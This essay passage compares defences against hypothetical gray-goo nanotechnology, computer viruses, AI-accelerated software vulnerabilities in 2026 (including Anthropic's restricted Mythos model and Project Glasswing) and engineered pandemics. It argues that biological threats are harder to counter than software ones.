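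He proposed a defence of a million stores of tiny robots, roughly one per town, each holding 88 kilograms. The robots would spread a net around the Earth and sweep the air in about 24 hours. The sky might go dark before the first sweep ended, but the replicators would then lack the sunlight to keep multiplying exponentially, so the defenders could catch up. The defence depends on the robots being in place beforehand.

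Freitas thought prepared defenders had other advantages. Their robots would not need to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. But he acknowledged that if the attackers stopped multiplying and only destroyed things, preparation would be the only advantage the defenders fully kept. He therefore imagined a permanent patrol of 10²¹ robots that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year.

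Finney noticed that Freitas's two sides were badly mismatched, with defenders who could inspect every cell on the planet and attackers who could not match the efficiency of grass. He thought gray goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone finished inspecting it. Robert Bradbury, who also took part in the discussion, replied that existing infrared sensors could already find very small hot spots. That helps with detection, but Finney's main complaint was that Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as easy.

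According to Freitas and Merkle, Joy called the proposed shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas had partly answered the autoimmune objection, because robots that cannot copy themselves cannot multiply out of control if they malfunction. But robots patrolling inside every living cell would still be very dangerous if someone hijacked them.

Freitas made the most detailed case for a shield, but he also wanted a narrow ban. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial foraging replicators, and for satellites to watch the Earth for unexplained heat.

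### Kurzweil's test case

Assemblers don't exist, so none of this can be checked against experience. Kurzweil instead used a replicator that did exist, the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, some people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. Kurzweil wrote in October 2000 that the defences had been "largely effective", and that the damage was much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and communications. He gave no source or calculation for this figure, but his general point was right, because viruses were a nuisance that led almost nobody to give up computers.

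He expected critics to object that computer viruses don't kill people, but he argued that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to release them and society's response is fairly relaxed. Fewer people would create a deadly replicator, and society would respond to it much more intensely.

The first part of this is plausible. Freitas and Merkle recount the journalist Clive Thompson's 2004 visit to Mario, an Austrian programmer whose website offered a free program for making malicious software. Thompson typed in a name, clicked "yes" a few times, and had a program that could erase a disk. Many users of such tools were teenagers showing off, and most of them would presumably not release smallpox. But a group like Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill people, so a deadlier weapon would attract it.

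The second part is less convincing because societies often respond after the first disaster. An intense response helps only if enough people survive to mount it and it works in time.

Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from computer security five months before Kurzweil's article, ten days after the "I Love You" virus struck. In his reply to Freitas's paper, he pointed out that people cannot reliably protect even their own computers, where they control the "laws of physics" and can inspect every byte. He asked why anyone expected to win the same contest in the physical world. He thought Freitas's battle plans were too neat, since real attackers would hide from the patrols and not wait for the nets.

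Kurzweil and Yudkowsky were both right about computers. Attackers constantly break into them, but the total damage is small compared with the benefits. They disagree about how much failure people can tolerate.

A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks works very well if each successful attack loses a company a day's work, because a thousand attacks will lose it only about one day. If a single success would end civilisation, the same defence gives about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand attacks (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With only ten attacks the chance is 99 per cent, so Kurzweil's argument that deadly weapons have fewer users does matter. But an average cost, such as his tenth of one per cent, is a poor measure of a danger that could end civilisation.

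### Software flaws in 2026

AI has since made the test much harder. Attackers usually get into a computer through a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets them do something its makers did not intend. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

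VulnCheck also found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. This is partly reassuring, because it means AI has not yet increased the exploitation of flaws faster than it has increased their discovery and reporting. But if the share is steady and the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, to roughly 1,400. The figures also leave out flaws attackers have found and kept secret, and they don't measure damage, which can be greater from one flaw in a widely used program than from a thousand others.

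Krebs on Security reported in October, in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, that Microsoft had fixed more flaws that month than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft can send a repair to hundreds of millions of computers over the internet, but attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw, and then attack anyone who has not installed the update.

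Much of the world's software belongs to small projects, some run by volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 per cent of the total, and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Some repairs may be missing from the list, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. An AI can search programs continuously, whereas a maintainer has to confirm each report, change the program without breaking it, and persuade people to install the new version.

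### A head start for defenders

In 2003 Joy said that people should do what they can to "give the good guys a head start", a remark that Freitas and Merkle quote. Anthropic tried to do this in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that the company did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

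This is a narrow limit of the kind Kurzweil favoured. Anthropic kept developing the model but restricted who could use it, and the plan required no other company's consent. It is less clear whether defenders gained much. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain. The ability to exploit flaws mainly helps attackers, although defenders can use it to work out which flaws are urgent.

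The head start was short. On 9 June, at most ten weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary customers did not get everything the selected organisations had. But open-weight models are only months behind, and people who download them can avoid such safeguards.

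Ten weeks may be enough for a company like Microsoft to fix many flaws, but it was not enough for the maintainers on Anthropic's list. Most of the flaws in their software were still not marked as fixed in November. Finding flaws is now quicker than repairing them, and a head start is useful only if it lasts until people have installed the repairs.

### Why biology is harder to defend

Evidence from software moderately supports Kurzweil. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, test a repair on thousands of machines without hurting anyone, and copy it almost for free. If they fail, they can often restore the data from a backup. The internet still works more than 25 years after Kurzweil's article, although Yudkowsky's complaint about its security is accurate.

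None of these advantages carries over fully to disease. Someone who finds a flaw in a program has usually gone some way towards repairing it, because an engineer can change the faulty lines, but doctors can't alter the cells of eight billion people when someone finds a way for a virus to infect them. Publishing the genome of the 1918 flu could help researchers develop a vaccine, but it did not protect anybody by itself.

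The COVID-19 pandemic showed how large the difference is. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December, because researchers had to try them on tens of thousands of volunteers and factories had to learn to make them. By then the disease had killed well over a million people. The response was as intense as Kurzweil had predicted, and eleven months was very fast for a vaccine, but it would have been far too slow for a disease that spread as easily and killed most of the people it infected.

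Glenn Reynolds, a law professor whom Freitas and Merkle quote, used the history of rocketry to argue that bans leave people defenceless. Britain restricted private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and in the Second World War German missiles hit London "rather than the other way around". But nobody in 1944 could shoot down a V-2. British rocket research might have produced missiles to fire back, but these would not have protected London. Keeping up with a dangerous technology gives a country the means to attack, but not necessarily a defence.

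Retaliation is even less useful against a pathogen that nobody can trace. The most dependable defences work without advance knowledge of the disease, such as cleaner indoor air, good masks, and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Unlike a software update, they take years to put in place, so governments have to pay for them long before an attack.
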